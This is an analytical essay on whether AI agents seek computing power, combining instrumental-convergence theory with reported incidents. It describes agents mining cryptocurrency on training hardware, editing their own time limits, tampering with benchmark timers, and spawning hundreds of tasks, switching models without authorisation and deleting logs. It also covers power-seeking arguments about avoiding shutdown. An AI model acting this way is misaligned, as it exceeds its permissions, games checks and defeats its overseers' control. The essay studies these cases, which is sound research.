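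An agent that uses probabilities has a similar problem. If the delivery planner is certain that it will never rent a faster machine, it has to divide zero by zero to calculate what would happen if it did. It can avoid this by occasionally renting one when it doesn't expect to. Demski and Garrabrant warn that an unpredictable trial can turn out differently from a regular habit, for instance if the rental firm gives new customers a discount.

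### How rough a self-model can be

Like Hibbard's self-modelling agent, the planner can value a faster processor without working out which routes the processor would help it find. To decide when to stop planning, whether to seek more speed and how much to protect its machine, it needs only rough estimates of how quickly its routes improve, how much a better route is worth and how likely the machine is to fail. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that a self-improving system needs a functional description of itself, including how it handles inputs, makes errors and responds to changes. Often the planner only needs to know which of two options is better. Schmidhuber notes that it may be easy to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worthwhile without calculating the utility of either choice.

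The table shows what happens if the planner is wrong by a factor of two about how quickly its routes improve. Delay costs 2 per second, and rent is 3 per unit of speed. The planner uses its mistaken estimate both to choose a machine and to decide when to stop.

| Planner's estimate of its rate of improvement | Planning time at speed 1, in seconds | Net value at speed 1, before rent | Machine it would rent | Net value on that machine, after rent |
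|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true rate | 18.3 | 47.3 | Speed 8 | 60.8 |
| The true rate | 16.1 | 47.8 | Speed 4 | 68.0 |
| Twice the true rate | 11.5 | 45.4 | Speed 4 | 63.0 |

On the office machine, the planner loses at most 2.5 per round because of the error. When it chooses a machine, it may pay for more speed than it needs, but it still does much better than the 44.8 it would get by staying at speed 1. If it misjudges the value of its machine by a fifth, the most it will pay to remove a 1 per cent risk over a hundred rounds will be somewhere between 38 and 57, instead of the correct 47.8, so it will still buy a fireproof cabinet that costs 20.

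A rough self-model is less reliable when the planner is close to the point where thinking stops being worthwhile. If the planner loses 12 for each second of delay, it should send out the vans at once. A planner that believes its routes improve twice as fast as they do will think for 2.6 seconds and lose 8.1 per round. It can correct the mistake by comparing a few of these rounds with a few in which it uses the rough route.

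## Whether most goals favour more compute

How much a faster or safer machine is worth to the delivery planner depends on the planner's goal. Bostrom and Omohundro claim, much more broadly, that agents with almost any goal have reason to seek compute.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these things, which he lists as self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes self-preservation as perhaps the most obvious item, and borrows Stuart Russell's example of a machine that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

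An agent may not be likely to pursue something just because it is useful. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, remarks that a billion dollars might help him pursue his ends, but that he is unlikely to try to get it because the money isn't worth the time. Similarly, the delivery planner's fastest machine, speed 8, gives it better routes than speed 4 but leaves it with 64.3 per round after rent instead of 68.0. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Speed 8 promotes the planner's goal more if that means improving the route, but speed 4 does if it means raising net value.

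Bostrom's example of an agent that keeps checking its 32 paperclips shows how a modest goal can use unlimited resources. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the agent miscounted or that a paperclip is defective. If each check finds and corrects nine tenths of the remaining errors, the first check raises the probability of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. The gain never reaches zero, so the agent never stops if it loses nothing by checking. But if success is worth 1 and each check reduces that value by a millionth, the agent should stop after four checks.

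In Bostrom's example, an agent that cares only about its home planet could use resources from elsewhere to build defences as well as computers. He argues that expansion can remain worthwhile for such an agent even if it gives later gains exponentially less weight, because it discounts the resources used in each later expedition by the same factor.

### Resources from regions the agent ignores

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, prove a version of the thesis. They divide the universe into n regions. At each step, the agent distributes its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. The resources it allocates to a region determine what it can do there, and its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. Its utility depends only on the final state of each region:

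U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent carries out whichever feasible strategy has the highest final utility.

An agent is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is the same for every state of that region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy still takes something from such a region if two conditions hold. The agent must be able to extract resources there and get back whatever it puts in, as with solar panels that generate at least as much energy as it took to make them. The extracted resources must also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them.

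Their example is a universe made of digits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which destroys the digit and yields a unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose region A contains 0000, region B contains 0110, and the agent's utility is the number of 1s in A. Using A alone, it has to burn two digits to change the other two, for a utility of 2. If it burns all of B, it can change every digit in A, for a utility of 4. Even if the agent also cares about B, every optimal strategy burns something in B as long as the state of B can change the agent's utility by less than 2.

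Some critics expect powerful agents to trade with people, or to leave them alone because resources are abundant elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer that abundance elsewhere gives an agent no reason to leave nearby resources untouched, unless taking them would use up more resources than it gains. In their model, the agent trades only as long as trade gains it more resources than force would.

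The model does not cover compute as an aid to thought. Its agent finds the best strategy without having to plan, and is not part of the regions it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge this, and leave the incentive to acquire computing power for future work on agents with limited reasoning. They suggest a crude substitute, in which the agent can act only once every hundred turns until it obtains certain resources. The agent would then have a reason to seek resources that let it act more often, but it would gain nothing from thinking faster.

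### What "most" means in the power-seeking theorems

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* how many goals favour a given action. They use Markov decision processes with finitely many states and treat a goal as a reward function, which gives each state a number.

In this example, a machine can either switch off for good or stay on and then settle permanently into state A or state B. It maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the state it ends in matters. The table lists every way to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three final states.

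| Reward for off | Reward for A | Reward for B | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases, and "most" in the theorems refers to this kind of count. For any reward function, the count covers every possible way of rearranging its rewards among the states. An action tends to be optimal if, for every reward function, at least as many arrangements strictly favour it as strictly favour the alternative.

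The proof uses symmetry. Whenever switching off is strictly best, swapping the rewards for "off" and A makes staying on strictly best. Each arrangement of rewards that favours switching off is therefore paired with one that favours staying on, so at least as many arrangements favour staying on. The theorems extend this reasoning to any environment in which one action leads to a copy of everything the other leads to, and possibly more. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who dies is stuck in one final state, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, including those very different from the game's usual score.

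Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the average reward an agent could obtain from there under many different goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the value of the best policy for reward function R, and γ sets the weight of later rewards. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting in s, because the agent cannot control where it starts. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the "off" state has a power of 1/2, and the state where the agent can choose between A and B has a power of 2/3.

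An action that gives an agent more power isn't always the better choice for most goals. In one example, an action that keeps three final states within reach has a power of 3/4, while another that keeps only two of them has a power of 2/3. But the action with more power is a detour on the way to the two shared states, so it is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. Buying a computer can be a similar detour, since it may let an agent do things it otherwise couldn't while delaying everything it could have done anyway.

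### From the theorems to real agents

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims:

- Goal Realization: certain things would make a wide range of goals more likely to be achieved.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they are likely to pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

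Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An agent with several goals may likewise decline a useful resource if the only way to get it conflicts with its other goals.

Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorems do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The theorems show a tendency to avoid shutdown, but the claim that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense is a conjecture. He thinks avoiding shutdown helps explain why people might fail to stop an agent that already seeks to disempower them, but not why it would seek to.

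His second objection is that the count depends on how a modeller divides up the states. Suppose designers replace the single "off" state with a network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has three states and the agent could otherwise settle into A or B, Dreamland contains the best of the five final states in three fifths of the arrangements, so most reward functions now favour going there. A defender could reply that a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states alike. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but accepting it means giving up the method of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive.

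Thorstad also objects that we learn little about what an agent will do by rearranging its rewards. An agent with rewards of 3 for "off", 2 for A and 1 for B switches off, even though it would stay on under four of the six possible arrangements. In his own example, Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would describe a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Training might similarly make some arrangements of an agent's rewards far more likely than others.

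Turner and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They note that designers try to specify good reward functions, so some arrangements of reward are more likely than others. But they add that it may be hard to find a reward function that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. They expect their main conclusions to extend beyond optimal policies and fully observable environments, but say that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

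Thorstad's objections are strong against using the count as a forecast, but weaker against an argument that starts from a known goal. The delivery planner, for example, has reason to rent a faster machine because its parcels are losing value. His distinction between pursuing something and pursuing it without limit still applies to the planner, which stops at a speed of about 4.6 when rent is 3 per unit.

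### Randomly drawn desires

Gallow grants that a superintelligent agent's desires might be random and asks what would follow. The desires of his imaginary agent, Sia, assign a number to every way the world could turn out. An observer who knows nothing about these desires expects the same number for every world, and thinks each number is as likely to be a given amount above that expectation as below it. Learning the number for one world gives the observer no information about the others.

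Gallow proves that, on these assumptions, given any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. This holds even if one act saves its processor from a fire and the other lets it burn, because the acts lead to different worlds and random desires favour neither. He concludes that people should not give better than even odds that Sia will make choices that promote its survival, cognitive enhancement or resources. One of his examples is an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and improving its own mind first would delay the delivery.

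He does find three biases when there are more than two options or several decisions in a row. One is towards acts that leave less to chance. If an observer's uncertainty about each world follows a normal distribution, the spread of Sia's possible expected utilities for an act is proportional to

√(Σ P(W)²)

where P(W) is the probability that the act leads to world W. The result is 1 for an act with a certain outcome and 0.71 for an even chance of two outcomes. A wider spread makes an act more likely to be the best of several, and also more likely to be the worst. Gallow thinks this may count against cognitive enhancement, because Sia can't know in advance what it would choose with a better mind.

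The second bias is towards keeping Sia's present desires, and the third is towards acts that lead to more choices later. Suppose Sia can take one of five prizes, offered on successive days, and the game ends when it takes one. It takes the first prize only if that is the best of the five, so it waits with probability 4/5. The third bias does not always favour survival, however. If Sia can either accept a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same decision again, the bias favours playing.

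One reply to Gallow is that most random desires would be easier to satisfy with more control over the future, so Sia should gather resources early and use them later. In an online discussion, Gallow answered that two of the biases he describes conflict here. More plans begin with a step that opens up choices, but such plans also tend to leave more to chance, and he didn't know which effect would be stronger. He added that critics should challenge his way of assigning probabilities to desires, and asked which alternative they would use.

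An obvious alternative is to assign similar values to similar worlds. The delivery planner values two worlds equally if they differ only in which computer planned the route. Such an agent values a computer only for its effects, whereas Sia may like or dislike owning one as much as anything the computer could achieve.

### If an agent can drop its goal

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute another item on Bostrom's list, the claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. If the planner abandons the goal of delivering parcels, it can then neglect parcels without failing to pursue any goal it has. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but deny that giving it up is irrational.

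However, the planner chooses its actions by predicting the value of the parcels. Before any change, it would predict that abandoning the goal would lower that value, so it would keep the goal. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, participants disagreed about what it means to have a goal. Gandhi, who cared about avoiding murder, would have refused a pill that made him want to kill. But an egoist who cares only about his own pleasure might accept a change in what pleases him.

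The objection affects compute only indirectly, because a faster processor would be useful for many goals an agent might adopt later. But an agent that judges the future by its present goal gets less from a lasting investment if that goal may change. Suppose a planner would lose 1,800 in value through the delay of installing an upgrade, then gain 1,916 from it over a hundred rounds. A one in five chance that its goal will change after fifty rounds reduces the expected gain to 1,724, so it should decline the upgrade.

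### Why compute is a strong candidate

Most resources help with some kinds of action and not others. A van is useful for moving parcels but not for calculating pi. Compute helps an agent choose, and agents with very different goals all have to choose. Suppose a goal gives each available action a random value between 0 and 1, and the agent has to examine an action to discover its value. If it examines k actions and takes the best, the average result is

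k/(k + 1)

The formula is the same whether the values concern parcels, paperclips or works of art. If the time needed to examine an action is worth 0.01, the agent should examine nine, for a net value of 0.81. A machine twice as fast reduces that 0.01 to 0.005, so the agent should examine 13, for a net value of 0.864. The faster machine is therefore worth about 0.054 to an agent with any goal of this kind, if the agent doesn't care about machines for their own sake.

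This last condition separates Bostrom's conclusion from Gallow's. Suppose the machine is free, but each agent also likes or dislikes owning it by a random amount, equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. Only 53 per cent of agents would take it, because the benefit of better choices is small compared with the range of their tastes. The share rises to 77 per cent if those tastes range from −0.1 to 0.1, and to 100 per cent if they range from −0.05 to 0.05. Whether most goals favour compute therefore depends on how strongly goals concern the means as well as the results.

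Turner and colleagues give a related example in an appendix. An agent has five possible final states, but reaching two of them requires finding a single correct action among an astronomical number. With rewards from 0 to 1, an agent that acts at random gets 1/2 on average. One that can work out how to reach three of the states gets 3/4, and one that can work out how to reach all five gets 5/6. Options are of little use to an agent that cannot find them, and better reasoning can help it do so. But their agent improves partly by learning about its environment, so not all of the gain comes from compute.

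The case is strongest for goals that consist almost entirely of thinking. As Benson-Tilsen and Soares recount, Marvin Minsky speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might turn the Earth into supercomputers to search for a proof. Other goals give an agent much less reason to seek compute, or none:

| Goal | Value of a machine twice as fast |
|---|---|
| Prove a hard theorem soon | High until the agent has a proof, then limited to checking it |
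| Deliver parcels before they lose value | 19.2 per round for the delivery planner at a delay cost of 2 per second |
| Make 32 paperclips | Small, unless extra checks are almost free |
| Fetch milk by an obvious route | Close to zero, or negative if installing it delays the trip |
| Use as little electricity as possible | Negative if the machine uses more power than it saves |
| Switch off at once | Zero |

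### Price, advice and rivals

Even when compute helps with nearly every goal, agents may not seek much of it. In the example with random values, examining a tenth action adds only 0.009 and examining a hundredth adds 0.0001. If getting the faster machine meant giving up 0.06, every agent that doesn't care about machines for their own sake would decline it. Gallow argues that what counts as a sacrifice depends on the agent's desires, so nobody can assume that agents sacrifice less for resources as their intelligence rises. This is an objection to people who expect a superintelligent agent to gain resources with little sacrifice.

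Some improvements in reasoning are also not worth the computation. An agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability can lose money to a bookmaker who exploits the inconsistency. But Bostrom points out that an agent that doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker may have little to gain from making its beliefs consistent.

Even with good routes from the traffic authority, the delivery planner may have some use for a faster machine. Suppose the authority supplies a route of quality 90 in one second, and each second of delay reduces net value by 2. On the office machine, improving the route further isn't worth the delay. At speed 8, the planner should spend another 1.7 seconds improving it, which adds 4.0 to net value. Without the authority's route, moving from speed 1 to speed 8 would have added 40.5. But the authority needs computers to supply its routes, so the planner now has a reason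 to protect those computers and its connection to them.

If rivals can retaliate, extra compute may not be worth taking even when it is free. Suppose the planner rents the office machine for 3 per round and could double its speed by taking over another department's server. It would gain 19.2 per round if it succeeded, but lose 44.8 per round if the firm caught and scrapped it. If the planner has no other way to get the extra speed, the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of being scrapped is below 30 per cent. If it can rent the same extra speed for another 3 per round, that chance must be below about 5 per cent.

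## How AI agents have behaved with compute and time limits

The delivery planner's utility function and model of the world are explicit, so we can easily explain why it would rent a faster machine. AI agents built on language models have neither in a form anyone can read. Researchers can see what such an agent did and sometimes the reasoning it wrote beforehand.

An agent might raise the time limit on a job from two hours to four for several reasons, all with the same effect. It may have worked out that it needs more time to think, which requires some model of its own thinking. It may have a habit of raising limits because training rewarded that. It may be imitating programmers, who often raise a limit when a job runs out of time. Or it may have misread its instructions.

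The purpose of the extra time also matters. If the agent is running a simulation, a longer limit lets it finish but doesn't help the agent deliberate. Compute is then useful as a tool, and even an agent whose thinking happens outside its world could have a reason to want it. Systems that engineers designed to respond quickly are no evidence either way, because the engineers valued the speed.

### Mining cryptocurrency on training hardware

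ROME is a language model that a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba trained to carry out long tasks with software tools. The team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes how a firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. When the researchers compared the alert times with their records of the agent's activity, they found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and that the agent had started the tool calls responsible.

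The team concluded that the agent had mined cryptocurrency on some of its graphics processors (GPUs) meant for training. It had also made unauthorised network connections. The agent did both without being prompted to, and its tasks didn't require either. The report doesn't include the prompts, the commands or anything the agent wrote about its reasons. It also doesn't state how many GPUs were involved, how long the mining lasted or whether it earned anything.

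Mining repeats calculations that have a small chance of earning a payment. These calculations don't help an agent think, and they take processor time away from other work. If the delivery planner gave half of the office machine to mining, it would lose 24.5 per round from slower planning, so mining would be worthwhile only if the coins were worth more than that. ROME's thinking probably ran on hardware that its programs couldn't use. In the team's set-up, the agent's code runs in an isolated sandbox, and a proxy passes each request for the model's next words to a separate service. But the mining did reduce the compute available for training that was supposed to improve the model.

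The agent could have valued the GPUs as a source of money. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes cryptocurrency as a way for agents to enter the economy, where they could set up businesses and exchange funds. But the technical report mentions no plan to spend the proceeds. It calls the agent's behaviour "instrumental side effects" and does not identify the goal that mining would have served. A LessWrong post, *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, claimed that the agent had decided money would help it finish its task, but commenters objected that this motive does not appear in the report.

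One of them quoted a follow-up statement attributed to Alibaba. According to the statement, a model assigned to investigate unusual processor use on a server simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process. If so, the agent probably misunderstood its task and imitated a familiar kind of security incident. However, the statement fits the report poorly, because it describes everything as happening inside an isolated sandbox with no outside effects, while the report describes activity beyond the sandbox and GPUs diverted from training. The two accounts may concern different episodes.

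Another commenter noticed that the incident appears in the report's section on training data, much of which came from stronger "teacher" models. It is therefore unclear whether ROME itself did the mining. The mining may also have been a habit, because training that rewards an agent for finishing a task can reinforce useless steps it took along the way. The incident is good evidence that an agent can divert compute without instructions, but no evidence that the agent valued compute for its own deliberation.

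### More time for an experiment

In 2024, Sakana AI and its university partners built a system that uses language models to propose machine-learning research ideas, write and run code to test them, and write papers about the results. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that when some experiments exceeded the time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one case the system changed the limit from two hours to four.

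The extra two hours were for the experiment, which trained a neural network, and would not have given the language model that wrote the code more time to reason. But the model could have used the results to decide what to do next, just as the delivery planner could use a traffic bulletin, so the extra time had instrumental value for the system.

The system also had little reason to prefer faster code. Changing a limit takes one line, while speeding up an experiment takes work, and nothing in the system's task penalized waiting. Sakana AI's announcement, *The AI Scientist*, describes the edit as an attempt to increase the chance of success.

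A simpler explanation is that the system responded to a timeout as many programmers do, by changing the time limit. In its notes, the system recorded that a run had timed out after 7,200 seconds and suggested raising the limit or finding a way to handle timeouts. An outside programmer who studied the released code found no instruction against changing the limit. The limit also seems to have been in the experiment file, which the system was supposed to edit. The published accounts differ on how clear the boundaries were. The 2024 paper describes "minimal direct sandboxing", while Dharna and colleagues describe a controlled sandbox.

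Other incidents from the same project look more like mistakes. In one run, the system added a command that made its script launch new copies of itself, which multiplied until somebody intervened. The system had been told in its prompt that a certain command would run after each change, and it may have taken this as an instruction to run the command itself. In another run, it saved the state of the neural network after every training step, which used nearly a terabyte of storage. Neither the extra processes nor the extra storage helped the system think.

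### Making a program look faster

Some benchmarks score an agent on how fast its program runs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that some agents had changed how the running time was measured instead of speeding up the program. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting how the scoring works. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a replication attempt, describes the rates of reward hacking that METR found on its research engineering tasks as unusually high.

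*Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that leading models cheated on GSO, a benchmark in which models have to make software faster. The models interfered with the evaluation, fitted their code to the test cases and removed features to fake improvements. To catch this, GSO's developers have GPT-5 examine each submission several times and take the majority verdict.

An agent that tampers with a timer gets no extra compute. If the delivery planner changed its clock to show that 16.1 seconds of planning had taken one second, the flowers would have wilted just as much. The planner has no reason to do this because its utility depends on the parcels, though it would have one if its utility depended on the clock.

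Reinforced habit is a strong explanation for why agents fake speed, since training on automatically scored tasks rewards anything that raises the score. Planning may also play a part, because the agent has to find the timer and work out how it affects the result. The agent needs a model of the scoring program to do this, but not a model of its own thinking.

### Hurrying near a context limit

A language model's context window is the amount of text it can consider at once, including its own earlier reasoning. The window serves as the model's working memory, so a model that responds to this limit is responding to a limit on its own thinking.

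Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved in Devin, the company's coding agent, when it judged that it was near the end of its context window. It summarised its progress and hurried to complete its fixes, sometimes taking shortcuts or leaving work unfinished even though it had plenty of room. It consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and gave these wrong estimates very precisely.

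The delivery planner would make a similar mistake if it had the wrong deadline. Suppose the depot gate closes after 20 seconds and the parcels lose no value while they wait, but the planner has the deadline as 10 seconds. It will send out the vans with a route of quality 63.2 when it had time to find one of quality 86.5.

Cognition tried telling the model not to hurry, but had to put reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. Its engineers got better results by switching on a version with a context window of one million tokens but stopping each session at 200,000. The model then behaved normally, apparently because it expected to have plenty of room left. Cognition gives no figures for how often the model hurried under each arrangement.

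Sonnet 4.5 also wrote notes to files without prompting, more often near the end of its context window. Files remain available after earlier text leaves the window, so the notes gave the model extra memory. Of these cases, this is the closest to an agent obtaining a resource for its own thinking. But the notes sometimes left out important details, and Devin performed worse when it relied on them instead of Cognition's own memory system. In some cases, the model used more tokens on summaries than on the problem.

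Training could have produced both habits. A model that wraps up its work before its memory runs out will complete more tasks than one that gets cut off, so training would reinforce this whether or not the model weighed the value of further thought. Cognition suspected that training had taught the model to anticipate how many tokens its tool calls would use, because the model ran many calls in parallel early on and became more cautious later. Such a habit still requires some estimate of how much memory is left, so Sonnet 4.5 probably had at least a rough model of one of its own limits.

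Later models may not hurry in the same way. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Cognition describes Claude Fable 5 working through the night and still reasoning clearly when its context was messy. This is a customer story on the developer's website, so it is much weaker evidence than a controlled test.

### Agents that ignored their budgets

Ramp Labs' *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* describes a more systematic test. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 real software problems, with a budget of 50,000 tokens for each, including its reasoning. A message showed the model how many tokens it had used and warned that it would fail the task if it ran out.

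The agent didn't try to save tokens. None of the more than 14,000 messages from several families of models mentioned the budget. Lowering the score for each token used made no difference. The researchers then gave the agent a tool for requesting a larger budget, which it never used in more than 5,000 turns. Extra tokens would have let it go on reasoning, so an agent that planned around its own need for compute should have made at least some requests.

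In a further test, the researchers stopped the agent when it reached the limit and made it choose between a larger budget and ending its work. The agent took the larger budget 97 per cent of the time when that was the default, and 79 per cent of the time when the prompt presented the two options neutrally. More tokens were equally valuable under both wordings, so the difference came from the prompt. Accepting the tokens isn't strong evidence that the agent valued them, because it had been told to finish the task and refusing would have ended its work.

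Ramp Labs then had other models decide whether a stopped agent should continue. Approving earned 1 point if the agent went on to succeed and nothing if it failed, while refusing always earned half a point, so it was better to approve whenever the probability of success was above one half. There were 100 cases, and in half of them the agent would succeed with more tokens.

| Model making the decision | Correct decisions from the state of the work | Correct decisions when told the probability of success |
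|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67% | 100% |

The models could compare a benefit with a cost when given the numbers, but most were little better than chance at estimating how much further computation would help. An agent that estimates the value of computation this poorly can't reliably tell when to acquire more. The models also relied heavily on advice. GPT-5.4 Mini made the right decision 98 per cent of the time after correct advice from a supposed colleague and 6 per cent of the time after wrong advice.

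### An agent that launched 826 others

*OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an agent in OpenAI's Codex coding system launched 826 additional tasks from a single prompt. The estimated charges came to $78,000, or about $94 per task. The agent had been asked to check a user interface, but it went on to work on servers, login systems and a software release. It was running on a test version of GPT-5.5 and switched to the stronger GPT-5.6 without authorisation.

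If the account is accurate, the agent obtained extra parallel computation and a better model, both of which an agent might seek if it understood that its own reasoning was limited. But the same behaviour could result from an error in which each task created new ones, much as the AI Scientist's script kept restarting itself. The agent may also have learned to delegate large jobs and then treated a small job as a large one. Cross attributes the incident to a failure to keep the agent within its assignment.

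Cross reports that the agent deleted most of the logs, which might have shown whether it had compared the benefit of more computation with the charges. The only source for the incident is a single news report, so it justifies further investigation but does not establish that agents seek compute for themselves.

### Written plans on InstrumentalEval

Researchers have also tested whether language models describe instrumental strategies when given an invented situation. InstrumentalEval, a benchmark from 2025, contains 76 such scenarios in six categories:

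- avoiding shutdown
- hacking computer systems
- running copies of itself
- hiding unwanted behaviour
- appearing aligned for strategic reasons
- deceiving people

None of the categories is about gaining compute to think better. Self-copying comes closest, but an agent might copy itself to survive. The models write about what they would do, so a high score may come from imitating stories about AI systems. Some prompts also encourage the behaviour they test for. For example, one asks a model organising a climate conference how it would deal with sceptics, including any steps that people might not notice.

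*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) tests how far a short instruction at the end of the scenarios can change the model's answers. One version encourages the model to keep control of the resources it needs to finish its task, and the other forbids deception, copying and resistance to shutdown. The scenarios are otherwise the same, so the difference between the two resulting rates measures the effect of the instruction.

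In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (October 2026), Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson used InstrumentalEval to test 16 versions of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved across three stages of its training. The model learned first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer to a mathematics or coding problem.

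GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1 for instrumental behaviour, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as positive. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same responses as a check. The table shows five of the versions.

| Stage of training | Positive responses out of 76 | Rate | Agreement between the two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 19 | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| After pairs of answers | 29 | 38.2% | 64.5% |
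| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 55.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% | 88.2% |

The rate rose early in training and later fell below its starting level. Between the first version in the table and the final model, 13 scenarios changed from positive to negative and three changed the other way. In a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters, the rate fell from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent, but Alparslan and colleagues tested only its first and last versions. They also checked whether the harmful wording of some prompts explained the decline. Removing a simple pattern linked to that wording left the difference unchanged.

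The peak is less certain than the final decline. At step 200, the two judges agreed on only 55 per cent of the responses, and they would have agreed on about half if each had marked 46 per cent positive at random. They agreed much more often on the final model's responses, partly because most of those were negative. Two judges who each marked 12 per cent positive at random would agree 79 per cent of the time.

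Response length could also have affected the result. Alparslan and colleagues limited every response to 1,024 tokens. If the later versions wrote longer reasoning, some may have reached the limit before describing a plan, which would lower their rates even if they would have planned the same things.

Alparslan and colleagues suggest that training a model by checking its answers to mathematics and coding problems gives it little incentive to gain resources, preserve itself or deceive. This fits the theoretical point that an agent's reasons to do these things depend on its goal and situation. A model that can't obtain more compute during training gets no reward for trying, even if more compute would help it solve the problems. The study therefore provides evidence about how training changes what models write about instrumental strategies, but very little about whether they value compute.

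### An experiment to separate the explanations

None of these cases compares how the same agent behaves when extra compute could help its own reasoning and when it couldn't. An experiment could make this comparison while keeping every other use of the compute the same.

Suppose somebody offers to rent the delivery planner a machine twice as fast as the one in the office. Another department will pay 3 per round to use it at night, when there are no routes to plan. In one version of the offer, the planner can move its own program to the new machine during the day. In the other, it can't, so the machine is idle during the day. The experimenter varies the rent and records the most the planner will pay.

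| Cost of delay, per second | Highest rent if the planner can run on the machine | Highest rent if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 16.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 27.5 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 12.4 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The difference between the two rents is the machine's value for the planner's own thinking. An agent that rents machines out of habit, or because it imitates people who do, should pay about the same in both versions. An agent that wants money should pay up to 3 in both. Random errors would make its offers less consistent but shouldn't produce a regular difference between the versions.

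How the difference changes with the cost of delay would be even more informative. It rises until that cost is moderate, then falls, because at very high costs the planner should send out the vans without planning. A habit of buying more compute whenever a task seems urgent would instead produce a steady rise.

For a language model, the experimenter would first have to measure how much extra compute improves performance. The UK AI Security Institute explains that an agent can use extra compute for one long attempt, with more time to explore and correct mistakes, or for several shorter attempts in parallel. The experimenter could give the agent different compute limits, record its success rate at each, and later compare the measured gain with what the agent will give up for a higher limit.

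The offer should also avoid familiar words such as "GPU", because the model's training text often describes people who want more of them. The experimenter could instead use tickets that have no meaning outside the experiment. Each ticket would give the agent another 10,000 tokens of reasoning in one version and no extra reasoning in the other. In both versions, tickets would have the same resale value and give the agent's programs the same amount of running time. An agent that valued the tickets more in the first version would have to connect an unfamiliar object with its own ability to think.

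*Instrumental Choices* (2026) comes closest to this design. It gave ten models seven tasks in matched versions. The differences between versions that had the largest effects were whether an instrumental action was necessary, permitted or useful. Two Gemini models took such actions in 57 of 336 runs (17 per cent), and the other eight models did so in 29 of 1,344 (2 per cent). But an action could be useful without improving the agent's own reasoning, so the results can't isolate the value of compute for thought.

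The study also shows why an experiment of this kind needs many different tasks. The gap between the Gemini models and the others was 14.8 percentage points, but with only seven tasks the 95 per cent interval ran from 5.2 to 26.6. Repeating the same tasks would not narrow the interval much, because a single unusual task can account for a large share of the gap.

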